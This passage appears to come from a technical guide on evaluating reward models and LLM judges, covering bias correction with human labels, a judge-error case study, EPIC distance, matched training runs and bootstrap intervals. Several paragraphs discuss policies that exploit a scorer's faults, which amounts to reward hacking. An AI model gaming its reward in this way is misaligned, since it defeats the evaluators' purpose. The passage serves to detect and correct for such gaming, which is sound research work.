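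When a judge agrees closely with people, researchers often skip this step and run their statistics on the raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. A plausible reason is that a consistent judge's scores contain little random noise, so even a small bias easily reaches statistical significance.

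The correction is especially useful for comparing policies trained against different scorers. It estimates the average human score regardless of which scorer version graded the responses, so a team can correct A's scores under version 1 and B's under version 2, then compare them. A worse judge mainly makes the estimate less precise. But the human labels must cover each policy's own responses, because a judge's errors can differ greatly between policies.

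*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen otherwise. Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions, and an answer key established which answers were actually correct.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Answer key | 4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 |
| Correction with error rates shared by both models | −33.0 |
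| PPI++ with labels for each model | 14.9 |

The judge could hardly tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. The judge's *J*, the share of correct answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The shared correction divides the raw difference by a single estimate of *J*, so it can enlarge a difference in the wrong direction but can't reverse it. PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, and its 95% interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, did not include the true difference. Fiedler advises distrusting every estimate when *J* is this low.

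Neither of those models had trained against the judge. A policy that has done so has probably found judge errors that are rare on the base policy's responses, so labels on those responses could miss most of the bias. Each checkpoint being compared also needs new labels. With a standard error of 3.8 points for each policy, the difference between two policies has a standard error of 5.3. Showing that a four-point lead is more than chance would take about seven times as many labels and judge scores, or somewhat fewer if people label both policies' answers to the same prompts and the team corrects the score differences directly.

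### Comparing scorers without training a policy

Training a policy for every scorer version takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know beforehand whether two versions will train similar policies. The simplest test is to rank the same responses with both versions and compare the rankings. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement, is the share of response pairs that the scorers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

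Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared ten open reward models on far more responses than usual. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for the Llama 3 models and 256,000 for the Gemma models. The rankings differed starkly, even between reward models from the same developer. No chat model would give most of these answers, so the result is better evidence of how scorers treat strange responses than of how they treat ordinary ones. It is still relevant, because training can lead a policy to produce strange responses.

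*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compared a rubric-based reward model with five open ones and warned against treating agreement as the goal, since the existing models may be wrong. Rankings also don't show how harshly each judge scores. In Sunkavalli's study, the judges' correlations with the human scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest judge averaged 219 points below the most lenient.

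Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure designed for training, called the EPIC distance. It first removes differences between two reward functions that can't change the best policy, then converts their correlation into a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. In general the first step is complicated, but *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that it is unnecessary when the reward depends only on the state an action leads to, which leaves only a correlation to calculate. When a scorer gives one number to a whole response, the natural equivalent is to subtract each prompt's average score before calculating the correlation.

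Skipping the subtraction can be badly misleading. Suppose one scorer gives three answers to an easy question scores of 8, 7 and 6, and three answers to a hard question scores of 3, 2 and 1. A second scorer gives the same answers 6, 7 and 8 on the easy question and 1, 2 and 3 on the hard one. The raw correlation is 0.81 because both scorers give higher marks on the easy question, even though they rank the answers to each question in opposite orders. After the subtraction, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1.

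Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits how much a team can lose by optimising one instead of the other. But the limit loosens in proportion to how much more often the optimised policies produce a behaviour than it appears in the comparison data. If a response makes up one in 200 of the data and the trained policy always gives it, the limit is at least 200 times looser. Training can make very rare responses common in language models, so for them the limit may be too loose to be useful.

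In Wahi's five-output model, how well scorer A agrees with the true reward depends on how the responses are weighted. When they are weighted by the base policy's probabilities, scorer A's scores have a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward and a distance of 0.19 from it. When they are weighted by the probabilities of the policy trained against scorer A at β = 0.05, the same scores have a correlation of −0.99 and a distance of almost 1.

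Later work on robots and simulated environments found other problems with EPIC. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) reports that EPIC is unreliable when the data cover few of the possible transitions between states. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue that EPIC's measure of loss misses what matters in practice. Under their definition of loss, a small EPIC distance doesn't limit the worst-case loss, and a large one doesn't imply any loss. Their alternative provides both guarantees, but it requires knowing how the environment responds to actions, and their proofs cover only finite environments.

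The evidence on whether EPIC predicts training results is mixed. Gleave and colleagues found that it did in their experiments, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, treats a low distance from the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. But in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the distance from a reference reward barely correlated with performance on two sets of simulated control tasks (rank correlations of −0.08 and 0.08). For language models, Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's starting point could decide whether training worked, which a comparison of scores alone can't reveal. If two versions disagree about the responses of an already trained policy, they will probably train different policies, but agreement doesn't guarantee similar ones.

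### Matching the training runs

A cross-scoring table can mislead if A and B differ in more than their scorers. For example, one policy has likely moved further from the base than the other, since the same β can allow more drift under one scorer version. The team can compare checkpoints at the same KL divergence, which shows how much improvement each scorer produces for a given amount of drift, or after the same amount of compute, which is more useful for deciding which scorer to adopt. The two comparisons can give different results, and plotting each policy's scores against both KL divergence and compute takes little extra work once the team has saved the checkpoints.

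The team should not use either training scorer to select the checkpoints it compares. If it uses version 1 to pick the best checkpoint of model A, which was trained against version 1, it is likely to pick one that has exploited version 1's faults. This inflates A's advantage when version 1 scores the comparison. The team can instead fix the training step or the KL divergence in advance, or select checkpoints with a third scorer on a separate set of prompts.

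Each version also needs several training runs with different seeds. With one run per version, a team might measure the home advantage fairly well but still know little about which scorer trains better policies. The home advantage is usually easier to estimate than the difference in quality. It equals half of (70 − 48) − (62 − 60), so it depends only on how far the two versions disagree about each policy. If a lucky run raises A's scores by the same amount under both versions, the home advantage does not change, but A looks like the better policy.

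Pairing the responses by prompt makes comparisons more precise. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 and the two policies' scores for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6. With 300 prompts, the difference between the policies has a standard error of 1.0 points, compared with 1.6 if each policy answered a different set of 300 prompts. Fiedler calculates intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing prompts at random with replacement and recalculating the result. Each draw keeps both models' answers to a prompt together. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow with fewer than 100 items, so this method suits larger test sets. The intervals account for variation from the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs, which the team should report separately.

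When there are more than two policies, their ranks need intervals as well. Six policies make 15 pairs, and if the comparisons were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of fifteen 95% intervals missed the true difference. Arawjo's software widens the intervals to allow for this and groups statistically indistinguishable policies into bands. A team can also recalculate the ranking in each bootstrap draw and report, for example, that a policy ranked from second to fifth in 95% of them. It should do this separately for each scorer version, because an average rank would hide the disagreement if one version placed a policy first and the other placed it last.
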